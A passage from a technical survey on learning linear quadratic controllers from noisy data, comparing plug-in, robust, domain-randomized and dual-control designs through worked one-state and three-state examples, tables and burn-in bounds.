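For the one-state system, Ψ∗ and J∗ are both 1.618 and ‖K∗‖ is 0.618, so the guarantee holds for ε up to 0.076. At that limit, the cost is guaranteed to be at most four times the optimum. This bound is loose, and it improves only in proportion to ε rather than ε², but it applies with much less data than the guarantees for certainty equivalence. On the same system, Simchowitz and Foster's condition requires ε to be below 0.0017, and Mania and colleagues' first theorem requires it to be below 0.0009. Since errors shrink like 1/√N, meeting Simchowitz and Foster's condition, which is 45 times stricter, takes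 about 2,000 times as many experiments. These are limits of the proofs, and the plug-in gain tolerates far larger errors on this system.

### A system that the plug-in design often destabilises

Dean and colleagues test their method on a simulated system with three states and three inputs. Every diagonal entry of A∗ is 1.01, the entries directly above and below the diagonal are 0.01, and the two remaining corner entries are zero. The other matrices are multiples of the identity matrix I:

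B∗ = I,  Q = 0.001 I,  R = I

Each state grows slightly if left alone and weakly affects its neighbours. Such systems occur when a network of units has to agree on a common value. Each experiment, or rollout, starts at zero and lasts six steps, with random inputs as strong as the noise. Even with 60 rollouts, which give 360 transitions for estimating 18 coefficients, the plug-in controller stabilised the true system in only about 80 of 100 runs.

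The cost matrices explain much of this. They weight inputs a thousand times more heavily than state deviations, so the optimal controller does very little. The system splits into three independent directions, which without control multiply the state by 1.024, 1.010 and 0.996 per step. Optimal control reduces these factors only to 0.961, 0.968 and 0.969. If the engineer estimates the first factor as 0.992 instead of 1.024, the plug-in design treats that direction as already stable and hardly acts on it, leaving the true closed-loop factor at about 1. With 60 rollouts, the standard error of that coefficient is about 0.023, so an underestimate of 0.032 or more is unlucky but not unusual. Errors that mix the directions add to the risk.

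The theorem's guarantee does not cover this system at 60 rollouts. The optimal loop recovers so slowly that Ψ∗ is about 32, so the guarantee applies only for ε below 0.006, which would take tens of thousands of rollouts. But the convex program can still have a solution for much larger errors, up to an ε of about 0.5 if the estimate happens to be right. The proof compares the robust controller with K∗, whose weak feedback tolerates little error, while the program can use stronger feedback that tolerates much more. At 60 rollouts, the engineer's protection therefore comes from the certificate that the program computes for the particular dataset, and the certificate holds if ε actually bounds the errors.

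Dean and colleagues also tried a variant that guarantees stability but not performance. It drops the factor 1/(1 − η) from the objective and minimises the cost on the estimated model subject to the small-gain constraint. This design becomes the plug-in controller when errors are small, which on the three-state system happens at an ε of about 0.022, again assuming the estimate is right. With larger errors, the constraint makes the feedback stronger than the plug-in controller's. The variant is an attractive compromise because the engineer doesn't have to decide in advance whether the estimate is good enough to trust.

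Umenberger and Schön (2018), in *Learning convex bounds for linear quadratic control policy synthesis*, used the same system and extended it to more states. They computed controllers from 50 rollouts, drew 5,000 new models from the 95% confidence region, and counted how many each controller failed to stabilize. The table gives the median over 50 repetitions.

| States | Optimal for the true system | Plug-in | Robust (Dean and colleagues) | Common Lyapunov | Sampled models |
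|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.6% | 28.75% | 0% | 0% | 0.10% |
| 6 | 95.37% | 58.41% | 0% | 0% | 0.18% |
| 9 | 99.6% | 81.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.24% |
| 12 | 100% | 94.28% | 0%, but no solution in 46% of cases | 0% | 0.27% |

The last two columns are separate designs, discussed below. The table's figures are shares of plausible models, not of runs on the true system. For the plug-in controller, though, the share of plausible models left unstable is roughly the probability of failure on the true system, if the engineer had no prior information about the coefficients. The 29% at 50 rollouts fits reasonably well with the one failure in five that Dean and colleagues saw at 60.

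The column for the optimal controller shows that, with three states, K∗, the controller that is best for the true system, would destabilise 62% of the models that the data leave plausible. A design that must stabilise all of these models has to rule out K∗, so its cost on the true system is higher until more data shrink the set. Umenberger and Schön themselves warn against ranking the methods by that cost alone, because the worst-case design is meant to limit the cost rather than make it low.

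### Sources of conservatism

A robust design is conservative when it gives up more performance than the data require. Part of the performance loss in Coarse-ID control comes from the error bound. With the theoretical bound, the program for the three-state system would have no solution with fewer than about 60,000 rollouts. The bootstrap makes the method usable, but it estimates the error by treating the fitted model as true.

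Describing the uncertainty with one radius for Â and another for B̂ loses more. Suppose the data for the one-state system come from a period when the gain −0.618 was already running, with only a little noise added to the input. The data then determine the closed-loop coefficient a − 0.618b accurately but leave a and b individually uncertain. For example, b might be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6, with a rising in step from 0.63 to 1.37. The gain −0.618 works equally well for all these models. But separate ranges for a and b also include the pair a = 1.37 and b = 0.4, for which the same gain gives a coefficient of 1.12 and an unstable loop. The robust design then guards against a system that the data have practically excluded.

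The twelve-state results in the table suggest that such losses can be severe. Dean and colleagues' program found no solution in 46% of cases, but the common Lyapunov design always returned a controller in the same experiments. The median share of plausible models it left unstable was zero, so the uncertainty itself did not usually rule out a robust controller.

The small-gain bound adds further slack because it considers only the size of the error and not its direction. In the one-state example the plug-in gain remains stable for any A∗ between −0.38 and 1.62, but the argument certifies only the symmetric range from 0.38 to 1.62. The factor 1/(1 − η) is also pessimistic about cost. For one state, known B∗ and fixed gains it's easy to solve the exact worst-case problem and compare, with Â = 1:

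| Margin on Â | Exact robust gain | Its worst cost | Small-gain design | Its worst cost | Certified cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.79 | 1.95 | −0.86 | 1.97 | 3.01 |
| 0.4 | −0.99 | 2.38 | −1.00 | 2.38 | 5.56 |
| 0.7 | −1.00 | 3.92 | −1.00 | 3.92 | 22.2 |

The substitute problem gives nearly the right gain, and the worst-case cost of that gain is barely above the minimum. But with a margin of 0.7, the certified bound is more than five times the highest cost that could actually occur. This would be a serious defect for an engineer who has to promise a maximum cost, but might not matter to one who only wants a good controller. The example makes the method look better than it would in general, because a system with a single state has little structure for the bound to leave out.

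### Less conservative designs

Umenberger and Schön replace the norm balls with samples. They draw models from the posterior, the probability distribution over models given the data, and keep those inside the 95% confidence region. The samples preserve the shape of the uncertainty, including any links between errors in A and errors in B. The design then minimises the average cost over the sampled models instead of the worst-case cost.

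The usual certificate of stability for one model is a Lyapunov matrix X, for which xᵀXx shrinks at every step when there is no noise. Requiring a single X to work for every sampled model makes the problem convex, and the resulting controller stabilises the samples and every weighted average of them. This is the common Lyapunov design in the table. It is safe but, as Umenberger and Schön say, highly conservative, since a controller can stabilise every model even when no single X works for all of them.

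Their main algorithm therefore gives each sampled model its own matrix Xᵢ. This introduces a term Xᵢ⁻¹ that makes the problem non-convex, so the algorithm replaces the term with its tangent at the current solution. With a single state, the tangent to 1/x at x = 2 is 1 − x/4, which never rises above 1/x for positive x. The matrix tangent likewise never exceeds Xᵢ⁻¹, and using it overstates the cost except at the current controller, where it is exact. Minimising this overstated cost therefore never increases the true average cost over the samples. The algorithm starts from the common Lyapunov solution and repeats this step until the cost stops falling, reaching a local optimum that may not be the best controller overall.

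The guarantee is weaker, however, because with finitely many samples the certificate covers only the sampled models. This mattered little in the experiments. With 100 samples in a space of 288 parameters, the controllers for twelve-state systems stabilised more than 99% of the new models. With three states and at least 800 samples, they stabilised the whole confidence region with very high probability. The sampled designs also had a significantly lower control cost on the true system than the designs based on norm balls. With only five rollouts, the norm-ball designs usually failed to produce a stabilising controller, while the sampled design succeeded in most trials. Umenberger and Schön leave open why so few samples are enough.

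They then tried the method on a physical rotary inverted pendulum, in which a motor turns an arm to keep a pendulum upright at its end. Each rollout started with the pendulum upright and ended when it had tipped by 20 degrees, which took at most five seconds. To get error bounds for Dean and colleagues' designs, they sampled 5,000 plausible models and used the largest distance from the least-squares estimate. The resulting ball contains the whole confidence region, and with few rollouts the design problems had no solution. The sampled design stabilised the pendulum with the same data and needed smaller motor signals. The approach can therefore work on hardware, but the test used a single device and the comparison put the norm-ball designs at a disadvantage.

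Another line of work still requires the controller to stabilise every model in the set, but tries to make the calculation exact. In *From noisy data to feedback controllers*, van Waarde, Camlibel and Mesbahi (2020) assume nothing about the noise distribution, only a known bound on the noise energy, for instance that the sum of wₜwₜᵀ over the experiment is no larger than a given matrix. Subtracting a model's predictions from the data gives the noise sequence that the model implies. The plausible models are those whose implied noise satisfies the bound, a condition that is a quadratic inequality in A and B.

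Stability is a quadratic inequality too. For a gain K and a positive definite matrix P, the requirement is that

P − (A + BK)P(A + BK)ᵀ

be positive definite for every model in the set. The problem is thus to decide when one quadratic inequality implies another. For ordinary quadratic functions f and g, where g is positive somewhere, a classical result known as the S-lemma gives the answer. It states that f ≥ 0 holds wherever g ≥ 0 if and only if some number α ≥ 0 makes f − αg nonnegative everywhere. For example, 4 − x² is nonnegative wherever 1 − x² is, and α = 1 proves it because the difference is always 3. van Waarde and colleagues extend the lemma to functions of matrices.

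*A Matrix Finsler's Lemma with Applications to Data-Driven Control* (2021) restates the result as a linear matrix inequality, which is a convex constraint. The data permit such a design if and only if some matrices P and L and a positive number β satisfy the inequality, and the gain is then LP⁻¹. The number of unknowns doesn't grow with the length of the experiment, so the method can handle large datasets. Van Waarde and colleagues also extend it from stability to performance.

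Van Waarde and colleagues call their design non-conservative, but this holds only within limits. One is that a single matrix P must work for all the models, a restriction that Umenberger and Schön tried to avoid. Van Waarde and colleagues leave the case where P varies with the model to future work.

The other limit is that the set can be no tighter than the noise bound. If the engineer knows only that each noise sample satisfies ‖wₜ‖² ≤ c, the corresponding energy bound for T steps is Tc, and van Waarde and colleagues acknowledge that this may be conservative. Just how conservative is easy to see with one state and known B∗. The plausible values of A∗ lie within

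√((Tc − r)/S)

of the least-squares estimate, where r is the sum of squared residuals and S is the sum of squared states. Suppose that the noise is uniform between −1 and 1, so that c = 1 and r is about T/3, and that the squared state averages 2. The margin is then about 0.58 however long the experiment lasts, because the numerator grows as fast as the denominator.

Gaussian noise is unbounded, but an engineer who knows its variance can use an energy bound that holds with 95% probability. With unit variance and 10,000 steps, this bound typically gives a margin of about 0.11, while ordinary regression gives a 95% margin of 0.014. The regression's confidence ellipsoid is therefore a better starting point for Gaussian noise. It can also be written as a quadratic inequality, so the same lemma applies.

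## The case for averaging over plausible models and acting to learn

Certainty equivalence designs the controller for a single model from the confidence set, and robust synthesis designs it for the worst one. Neither accounts for how plausible the other models are. Both also treat the data as given, although the engineer's inputs produced them. Some methods therefore minimise the average cost over the plausible models, and others choose inputs partly to learn about the system.

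### Minimising the average cost

Domain randomization chooses the gain K with the lowest expected cost E[J(A, B, K)], where (A, B) is drawn from a distribution over plausible models. In practice the engineer draws M models and minimises their average cost. Tobin and colleagues introduced the method in robotics in 2017. They randomly varied the appearance of simulated scenes during training so that an object detector would also work on real images. Later work randomly varied the simulator's physical parameters to train controllers for real robots. Vidyasagar had proposed a similar criterion for control in 2001, but with a fixed distribution instead of one that depends on data. The sampled design of Umenberger and Schön in the previous section belongs to the same family.

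Averaging guards against instability without an explicit constraint. If the gain K fails to stabilise a model, its cost on that model is infinite. If K fails on a set of models with positive probability, however small, its average cost is infinite too. A gain with a finite average cost must therefore stabilise almost every model in the distribution, and when the average is taken over M sampled models, it must stabilise all M.

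The average has a closed form in the one-state example with B∗ = 1 known and Q = R = σ = 1. If A is equally likely to be anywhere within a margin h of Â, the average cost is

(1 + K²) [artanh(Â + h + K) − artanh(Â − h + K)] / (2h)

For Â = 1 and h = 0.7, the set from 0.3 to 1.7 used earlier, the best gain is −0.87. The plug-in gain leaves the top 6% of models unstable, so its average cost is infinite.

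| True A∗ | Plug-in (K = −0.62) | Lowest average cost (K = −0.87) | Lowest worst-case cost (K = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 2.57 | 3.92 |
| 1.0 | 1.62 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 1.2 | 2.09 | 1.97 | 2.08 |
| 1.5 | 6.22 | 2.93 | 2.67 |
| 1.7 | infinite | 5.76 | 3.92 |
| Average over the set | infinite | 2.30 | 2.48 |

If the estimate is right, averaging gives a control cost 10% above the optimum, compared with 24% for the worst-case design. However, averaging protects less well than the worst-case design near the upper end of the set.

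That protection can be very weak. A gain of −0.71 only just stabilises the model with A = 1.7, where its cost is 76, yet its average cost over the set is 3.3. As the gain approaches the point where this model becomes unstable, the model's cost grows like one over the remaining distance. Few models are so badly affected, so the average grows only like the logarithm of that cost. A low average therefore doesn't rule out a very high cost on one model, which might be the true one.

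### How averaging compares with the other two designs

Fujinami and colleagues compare the three designs using the same N experiments and the same least-squares estimate. Their robust design minimises the worst-case excess cost, and the randomized design minimises the average cost over a distribution centred on the estimate.

Their bound for the randomized design has two main parts. With constants left out, the excess cost is at most

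tr(H FI⁻¹)/N + tr(VH)

where V is the covariance of the sampling distribution. The first term comes from the error in the estimate, and the second is the price of spreading the samples out. Setting V to zero removes the second term, but it also removes any protection, because the design then becomes certainty equivalence. Fujinami and colleagues want as much spread as possible without a slower rate. They choose the uniform distribution over the confidence ellipsoid, whose covariance shrinks in proportion to FI⁻¹/N, so the second term takes the same form as the first.

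| Design | Leading term of the bound | Burn-in grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(H FI⁻¹)/N | ‖P∗‖¹⁰ |
| Domain randomization | tr(H FI⁻¹)/N | ‖P∗‖¹¹ times max(1, ‖B∗‖)¹⁶ |
| Robust synthesis | d‖H FI⁻¹‖/N | the larger of ‖P∗‖⁴ and 1/r² |

The last column omits factors that all three designs share. The radius r measures how easily one controller can stabilise systems near the true one. Every set of models within r of the true parameters must contain one whose plug-in controller keeps the state variance of all the others below a fixed bound. In the worst case, r is so small that 1/r² is of order ‖P∗‖¹⁰ and the robust design has no advantage, but r is often much larger. When r isn't the limiting factor, doubling ‖P∗‖ multiplies the number of experiments that suffices by 16 for robust synthesis and by 1,024 for certainty equivalence.

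The 1/N bound for the robust design shows that the slower 1/√N rate in Dean and colleagues' guarantee was not the price of robustness. What may remain is a constant factor. Take two diagonal matrices in place of H FI⁻¹, with d = 3:

- For diag(2, 2, 2), the trace is 6 and d times the norm is 3 × 2 = 6.
- For diag(5, 0.5, 0.5), the trace is again 6, but d times the norm is 3 × 5 = 15.

The ratio for diagonal matrices runs from 1, when estimation errors matter equally in all directions, to d, when they matter in only one. Errors cannot matter equally in all directions if every entry of A and B is unknown, because there are then d = n² + nm parameters but only nm entries in the gain. Errors in at least n² independent directions therefore leave the gain unchanged to first order and add nothing to the trace. With three states and three inputs, at most 9 of the 18 eigenvalues are nonzero, so the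 robust bound is at least twice the trace.

It is an open question whether the robust design performs worse by this factor. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that it does, arguing that a worst-case design responds to the single most harmful error in the set. The answer depends heavily on which worst case the design considers. The following gains are for the one-state example with Â = 1, where the plug-in gain is −0.618.

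| Margin h on Â | Lowest average cost | Lowest worst-case excess cost | Lowest worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.708 | −0.736 | −0.986 |
| 0.2 | −0.641 | −0.651 | −0.794 |
| 0.1 | −0.624 | −0.626 | −0.703 |

When the margin halves, the gain with the lowest worst-case cost moves about halfway to the plug-in gain. The other two gains move about three quarters of the way, so with enough data their distance from the plug-in gain is negligible compared with the estimation error.

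There is a rough argument that the same holds for larger systems. When errors are small, the excess cost of K on a model is approximately a squared distance between K and the best gain for that model. The confidence ellipsoid is symmetric about the estimate, so each plausible model has an opposite, and the best gains for the two lie on opposite sides of the plug-in gain. Moving K towards one moves it away from the other, so the worst-case excess cost is lowest close to the plug-in gain. If this is right, the conjecture fails for the rule that Fujinami and colleagues analyse, and the lasting penalty applies instead to the more usual rule, which minimises the worst-case cost itself.

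Their simulations, which use Dean and colleagues' three-state system with 500 random seeds per test, seem to support the conjecture. Both the randomized and the robust controllers stabilised the system with fewer experiments than the plug-in controller. After an initial period, the median excess cost of the randomized design fell faster than that of the robust design and eventually matched that of certainty equivalence. But robust problems are hard to solve exactly, and a more cautious substitute can converge more slowly than the exact rule.

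Another experiment used a simulated pendulum, a nonlinear system, with 100 seeds. The controller repeatedly planned a short sequence of inputs, using either the estimated model alone or the average cost over a sample of models. Averaging again did better with little data, and the two methods converged at the same rate. This experiment did not include a robust design.

The evidence that averaging helps when data is scarce is therefore experimental. No theorem yet shows that randomization shortens the burn-in, and the existing proof requires a stricter condition than the one for certainty equivalence. The obstacle is the same as in the example with K = −0.71. The controller with the lowest average cost over a wide distribution may have a very high cost near the true system, and Fujinami and colleagues cannot rule this out.

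### Computing and certifying the averaged controller

For these tests Fujinami and colleagues used gradient descent, starting from the plug-in gain. At each step their algorithm adds up the cost gradients of the sampled models that the current gain stabilises. It leaves out the others because their costs are infinite, even though those models most need attention. The algorithm worked in the simulations, but there is no proof that it converges.

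In the companion paper *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) study when gradient descent finds the gain with the lowest average cost. With a single system, the excess cost is at most a constant times the squared gradient, so a zero gradient means that the gain is optimal. With several systems, this argument fails because their gradients can cancel. The researchers prove convergence to the global optimum if the models are sufficiently alike, but the condition is strict. In the one-state example, the coefficients of all the models would have to lie within about 0.00000014 of each other. Like other bounds in this field, this one may be far stricter than the method needs.

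Their algorithm also needs a starting gain that stabilises every sampled model, which can be hard to find. They avoid having to find one by discounting the cost, so that a cost incurred t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ. With a small enough γ, even an unstable system has a finite discounted cost. Without any control, the three-state system grows by a factor of at most 1.024 per step, so its discounted cost is finite for γ below about 0.95. The algorithm starts with such a γ, improves the gain, raises γ a little and repeats until γ reaches 1.

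*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) adapts another standard method, which alternates between computing the cost of the current gain and improving the gain. The improvement step has a simple formula for one system, but the formula doesn't apply to several systems because a single gain has to satisfy an equation that combines them all. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) lets the input depend on several past states as well as the current one. Past states contain information about which model generated them, and the paper's examples indicate that controllers with memory are better at stabilising many systems at once.

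None of this guarantees stability for models the engineer did not sample. Modares (2026), in *Data-Driven LQR with Uncertainty Refinement and Domain Randomization*, addresses this gap in two parts. The first constructs the set of plausible models when the state measurements are noisy and the noise levels are unknown. Like van Waarde and colleagues, Modares discards models whose implied noise violates a bound, but then uses the remaining models to tighten the bound and repeats the process.

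The second part minimises the average cost over a sample from this set, while requiring stability for the whole set. To show how restrictive a common Lyapunov function can be, Modares gives the example

A(η) = [ 0.4  1 − η ; η  0.4 ],  0 ≤ η ≤ 1

Without control, this system is stable for every fixed η, with a spectral radius of at most 0.9. But if η switched between 0 and 1 at every step, the state could grow by a factor of 1.3 every two steps. A Lyapunov function common to all η would rule out such growth, so none exists, even though the true η never switches. Modares divides the range of η into four cells and certifies stability with a separate Lyapunov function for each cell.

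The algorithm works with a fixed sample and corrects each proposed gain, if necessary, so that it has a stability certificate in every cell. Each accepted step lowers the average cost over the sample, and every gain along the way stabilises the whole set. The guarantee depends on the true system being in the set. The certificates also have to cover the corners of every cell, and a box in 18 dimensions has 262,144 corners. Modares removes redundant constraints, but size could still be a problem for larger systems. The bound on the true system's cost also needs a separate term for how far one model's cost can exceed the average.

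### Choosing inputs for what they reveal

Sometimes no fixed gain is good enough, whatever the design rule. Suppose that

xₜ₊₁ = 1.5xₜ + buₜ + wₜ

where b is either 1 or −1 and the engineer doesn't know which. Stabilising the system requires K between −2.5 and −0.5 if b = 1, and between 0.5 and 2.5 if b = −1. No gain satisfies both conditions, so the average cost and the worst-case cost are infinite for every K. Yet a single test resolves the problem. If the noise has standard deviation 1 and the engineer applies an input of 10 from the zero state, the next state will be close to either 10 or −10.

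Control engineers call this dual control, because an input both steers the system and produces information about it. Feldbaum formulated the problem in 1960. An exact solution must weigh the present cost of each input against its effect on all future estimates and decisions. This can rarely be computed, so practical methods approximate the value of information. Targeted exploration focuses on the parameters that matter for control, as Wagenmaker and colleagues' experiments did in the plug-in setting.

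Umenberger and Schön's *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) combines this idea with elements of certainty equivalence and robust synthesis. It minimises the cost on the estimated model, as certainty equivalence does, but requires the controller to stabilise every model in the confidence set. Dean and colleagues' stability-only variant did the same with a single error radius. Umenberger and Schön keep the shape of the confidence ellipsoid, so the design can respond to the particular parameters that prevent the use of the plug-in controller.

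They divide the available time T into an exploration phase of Tₑ steps and an exploitation phase. They design the first controller at the start and the second at the end of the exploration phase, when they have the new data. The first controller affects what those data will reveal, so the calculation at the start includes a forecast of the second phase. Its objective is

Tₑ · J(first controller) + (T − Tₑ) · J(second controller)

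with both costs calculated on the current estimate. The first controller must stabilise every model in the current confidence set. In the forecast, the second needs to stabilise only the smaller set that will probably remain after the first phase. To predict that set, the method calculates the average size of the states and inputs under the first controller, which determines how much information the phase will produce. Larger movements in a poorly known direction cost more now, but they shrink the set in that direction and let the second controller come closer to the plug-in design.

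The predicted information is quadratic in the system's responses, which makes the problem nonconvex. Umenberger and Schön replace the quadratic with a linear lower bound. The problem is then convex once one scalar is fixed, and they choose that scalar by trying a range of values.

Umenberger and Schön tested the method in 1,000 simulated runs of a two-state system over 100 steps. They compared it with a controller that used the same robust stability constraint without deliberate exploration, and with a "greedy" one that explored by adding random noise to the input. The dual controller had the lowest total cost. The greedy one performed slightly better in the second phase, but not by enough to offset the cost of its exploration. This is hard to reconcile with the set-up, in which the noise was tuned so that both methods would have the same exploration cost. The true system was also stable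 without control, and the comparison did not include a plug-in controller without the stability constraint, so the experiment provides little evidence about performance when instability is a real danger.

Another limitation is that the design calculates costs as if the estimate were exact, so it assigns no value to a more accurate estimate except where the stability constraint binds. Once the plug-in controller stabilises the whole confidence set, the design provides no incentive to explore, even if better estimates would reduce the true cost.

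### When feedback hides the error

Data collected under a fixed gain K reveal only A∗ + B∗K, so a plug-in learner that never explores can settle on a wrong model. Suppose that in the one-state system, where both true values are 1, the learner estimates a = 1.356 and b = 1.5. Its plug-in gain is −0.711, and it predicts a closed-loop coefficient of

1.356 − 1.5 × 0.711 = 0.289

The actual coefficient, 1 − 0.711, is also 0.289. Every observation agrees with the prediction, so further data under this gain give the learner no reason to change its estimate. The excess cost is about 0.025 per step, or 1.5% of the optimum. Over a million steps it adds up to roughly 25,000, compared with the regret of about 1,340 calculated earlier for a plug-in learner that adds noise.

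Researchers recognised the problem in the 1980s. Lin and colleagues argued in 1985 that self-tuning controllers can fail to converge to the optimum for many cost criteria, as Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026) recount in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*. Polderman showed in 1986 that convergence to the best linear quadratic controller generally requires identifying the true parameters.

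Some parameter errors are harmless, though. *Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) considers parameter changes that leave the closed loop unchanged under the optimal gain, and so cannot be detected from data collected under that gain. Controller identifiability holds if none of these changes alters the optimal gain to first order. In terms of the earlier matrices, every direction with zero Fisher information under optimal feedback must also have zero weight in the cost Hessian H.

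Liu shows that this condition determines how fast regret must grow. He measures the worst regret over systems near a known nominal model, in a neighbourhood that shrinks like T^(−1/4). Under suitable conditions on the noise, the best achievable regret grows like log T if the condition holds and like √T if it fails. If the optimal gain does not change to first order in any direction, regret stays bounded.

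With the usual cost, which penalises every input, controller identifiability is a demanding condition. If A∗ is invertible, it holds only when data collected under optimal feedback determine all the unknown parameters. Vignola and colleagues study the case where some or all inputs carry no penalty. In the one-state system with R = 0, the optimal gain is K = −a/b, which makes the closed-loop coefficient zero. The only parameter changes that data under this gain cannot detect are those that multiply a and b by the same factor, and these leave the optimal gain unchanged. A plug-in learner always predicts a closed-loop coefficient of zero here, so its model can match the data only if the true coefficient is also zero, in which case its gain is optimal.

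Vignola and colleagues prove that a plug-in learner then has expected regret of order log²T. Their algorithm adds noise only during a warm-up whose length grows like log T. After that, it applies the plug-in gain and updates the estimate at regular intervals. If the estimated model has no valid solution, or the gain or the state becomes too large, it returns permanently to a safe controller. The engineer must supply this stabilising controller, rough bounds on the system and the total number of steps. The condition concerns the unknown true system, so the engineer generally can't check it in advance.

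Free inputs alone are not enough. Vignola and colleagues construct a family of two-state systems in which one unknown number θ determines how the input affects the first state. At θ = 0 the best input is always zero, so a learner that behaves optimally learns nothing about θ. Near zero, systems with opposite signs of θ require opposite inputs, but those inputs are too small to reveal the sign quickly. The worst regret over this family is at least

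0.00036√T − 2.4

when inputs are free. The bound proves that √T growth is unavoidable, although it becomes positive only after about 44 million steps.

Prior knowledge can restore controller identifiability. When R = 0, knowing the range of B∗ (the directions in which inputs can push the state) is enough, even if the strength of the push is unknown. Vignola and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated cart that balances a pole. The pole's length fixes the ratio between the effects of a force on the two velocities, so measuring the pole is enough to determine the range of B∗. They ran two learners for 700,000 steps with 100 random seeds, and chose the warm-up length and safety thresholds by hand because the theoretical values were too conservative. The regret of the learner that was given the ratio was consistent with the slow growth in the theorem. The other learner had to estimate the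 two effects separately, and its regret grew visibly faster.

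## How much data it takes before the plug-in controller is stable

Fujinami and colleagues give a one-state example in which a small error determines whether the plug-in controller works. The true coefficients are A∗ = 1.05 and B∗ = 1, the engineer knows B∗, and the cost weights are Q = 1 and R = 1000. Without control, the state grows by 5% per step. The cost function penalizes inputs so heavily that even the best controller does little more than stop this growth. Its gain is −0.106, and the closed loop multiplies the state by 0.944 at each step. With noise of unit variance, the lowest possible cost is 112.4.

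If the engineer estimates Â = 1.01, the plug-in gain is −0.042 and the true closed-loop coefficient is 1.008, so the loop is unstable. Other estimates give the following results.

| Estimate Â | Plug-in gain | True closed-loop coefficient | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | −0.042 | 1.008 | infinite |
| 1.02 | −0.056 | 0.994 | 217 |
| 1.03 | −0.072 | 0.978 | 29.6 |
| 1.04 | −0.089 | 0.961 | 4.4 |
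| 1.045 | −0.097 | 0.953 | 0.91 |
| 1.05 | −0.106 | 0.944 | 0 |
| 1.055 | −0.115 | 0.935 | 0.69 |
| 1.06 | −0.124 | 0.926 | 2.4 |
| 1.07 | −0.142 | 0.908 | 8.0 |
| 1.08 | −0.159 | 0.891 | 15.3 |

Close to the true value, the excess cost is roughly 31,300 times the squared error. For an error of 0.005, this approximation gives 0.78, and the actual excess cost is 0.91 for an underestimate and 0.69 for an overestimate. For an error of 0.03, it gives 28, but the actual excess cost is 217 for an underestimate and 15 for an overestimate.

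The asymmetry comes from the denominator of the cost formula, which for this system reads

excess cost = 1112 (K − K∗)² / (1 − (1.05 + K)²)

An underestimate makes the feedback too weak, so the closed-loop coefficient 1.05 + K approaches 1 and the denominator approaches zero. An overestimate makes the feedback too strong, which wastes effort but moves the loop away from instability. The plug-in gain fails for every estimate below about 1.016, only 3% under the true value, and for estimates above about 2.46.

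### The price of a margin

For an interval of moderate width, the gain with the lowest worst-case cost is the optimal gain for the top of the interval, because the most unstable model has the highest control cost. An engineer with the interval 1.01 ± 0.05 would therefore design for 1.06 and incur an excess cost of 2.4 instead of an infinite cost. This works only if the interval contains the true value. With a margin of 0.005 around the same estimate, the engineer would design for 1.015, and the loop would still be unstable.

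If the estimate is exactly right, the margin only raises the cost. Designing for the top of the range 1.05 ± 0.01 raises it by 2.4, and designing for the top of 1.05 ± 0.005 raises it by 0.7.

To express this as an amount of data, suppose each experiment starts from zero and runs for 10 steps, with random inputs as strong as the noise. The standard error of Â is then about 0.091/√N. The next table compares the plug-in controller with a controller designed for the estimate plus two standard errors. The comparison assumes the estimate is normally distributed around the true value, which is a rough approximation for the smallest datasets.

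| Experiments | Standard error | Chance that plug-in gain is unstable | Chance that gain with margin is unstable | Excess cost with margin if estimate is exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.041 | 20% | 0.2% | 65 |
| 10 | 0.029 | 12% | 0.07% | 40 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 5% | 0.01% | 24 |
| 40 | 0.014 | 0.9% | under 0.001% | 14 |
| 80 | 0.010 | 0.04% | under 0.001% | 8 |

With five experiments, the margin is worth using because it cuts the risk of failure from one in five to about one in 400, even though it can raise the cost by more than half. With 80 experiments, the plug-in gain almost never fails, so the margin mostly just adds cost. In the quadratic range, the average excess cost is proportional to s² for the plug-in design, where s is the standard error, and to s² + (2s)² = 5s² for the design with the margin. Leaving aside the rare failures, the margin therefore makes the average excess cost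 five times larger.

The change from one situation to the other is fairly sharp because the chance of failure falls much faster with N than the excess cost does. An engineer who accepts one failure in a thousand could drop the margin after about 70 experiments. That number is specific to this system, and calculating it requires knowing A∗.

### What the theorems guarantee

The plug-in design tolerates an underestimate of 0.034 here, but the general theory guarantees far less. Fujinami and colleagues apply a bound from Simchowitz and Foster that requires the error to be below 1/(256‖P∗‖⁵). Since P∗ is 112.4, the limit is about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Keeping two standard errors below that limit would take nearly 10²⁴ experiments, whereas 20 give a 95% chance of a stable loop.

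Fujinami and colleagues then get a much larger radius for the robust design by analyzing this system directly. For any set of values between 0.3 and 1.8, the optimal gain for the largest value keeps the closed-loop coefficient between −0.97 and 0.97 across the whole set. A single controller can therefore stabilize every model in any set that lies within 0.75 of the true one. One experiment already gives a standard error of 0.09.

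The figure 0.75 comes from an argument about one particular system, while 2 × 10⁻¹³ comes from a theorem that has to cover every system with the same P∗, of any dimension and with errors in any direction, so comparing them does not show that robust synthesis needs 10²⁵ times less data. A fairer comparison uses the error each design actually tolerates. For any interval of models narrower than 2, a single gain stabilises every model in it, so the robust design tolerates a margin of almost 1. The plug-in design tolerates an underestimate of 0.034. The ratio is 29, and since errors shrink like 1/√N, the robust design needs about 850 times less data on this comparison.

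The published burn-in bounds differ by far more. They grow with ‖P∗‖¹⁰ for certainty equivalence and, on this system, with ‖P∗‖⁴ for robust synthesis, so their ratio is about two trillion. Robust synthesis does need less data here, but its advantage is much smaller than that ratio. Domain randomization has the largest bound of the three, yet it needed fewer experiments than certainty equivalence in simulations, so the bounds seem to put these two methods in the wrong order. A method's bound may be larger only because its proof is less refined.

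More specific bounds can come close to the truth. Vignola and colleagues follow the argument of Mania and colleagues and keep track of how fast the plug-in gain changes with the model. If this rate is at most C, a model error of ε moves the gain by at most Cε and the closed-loop matrix by at most ‖B∗‖Cε. The loop stays stable if

ε ≤ (1 − γ) / (2τ‖B∗‖C)

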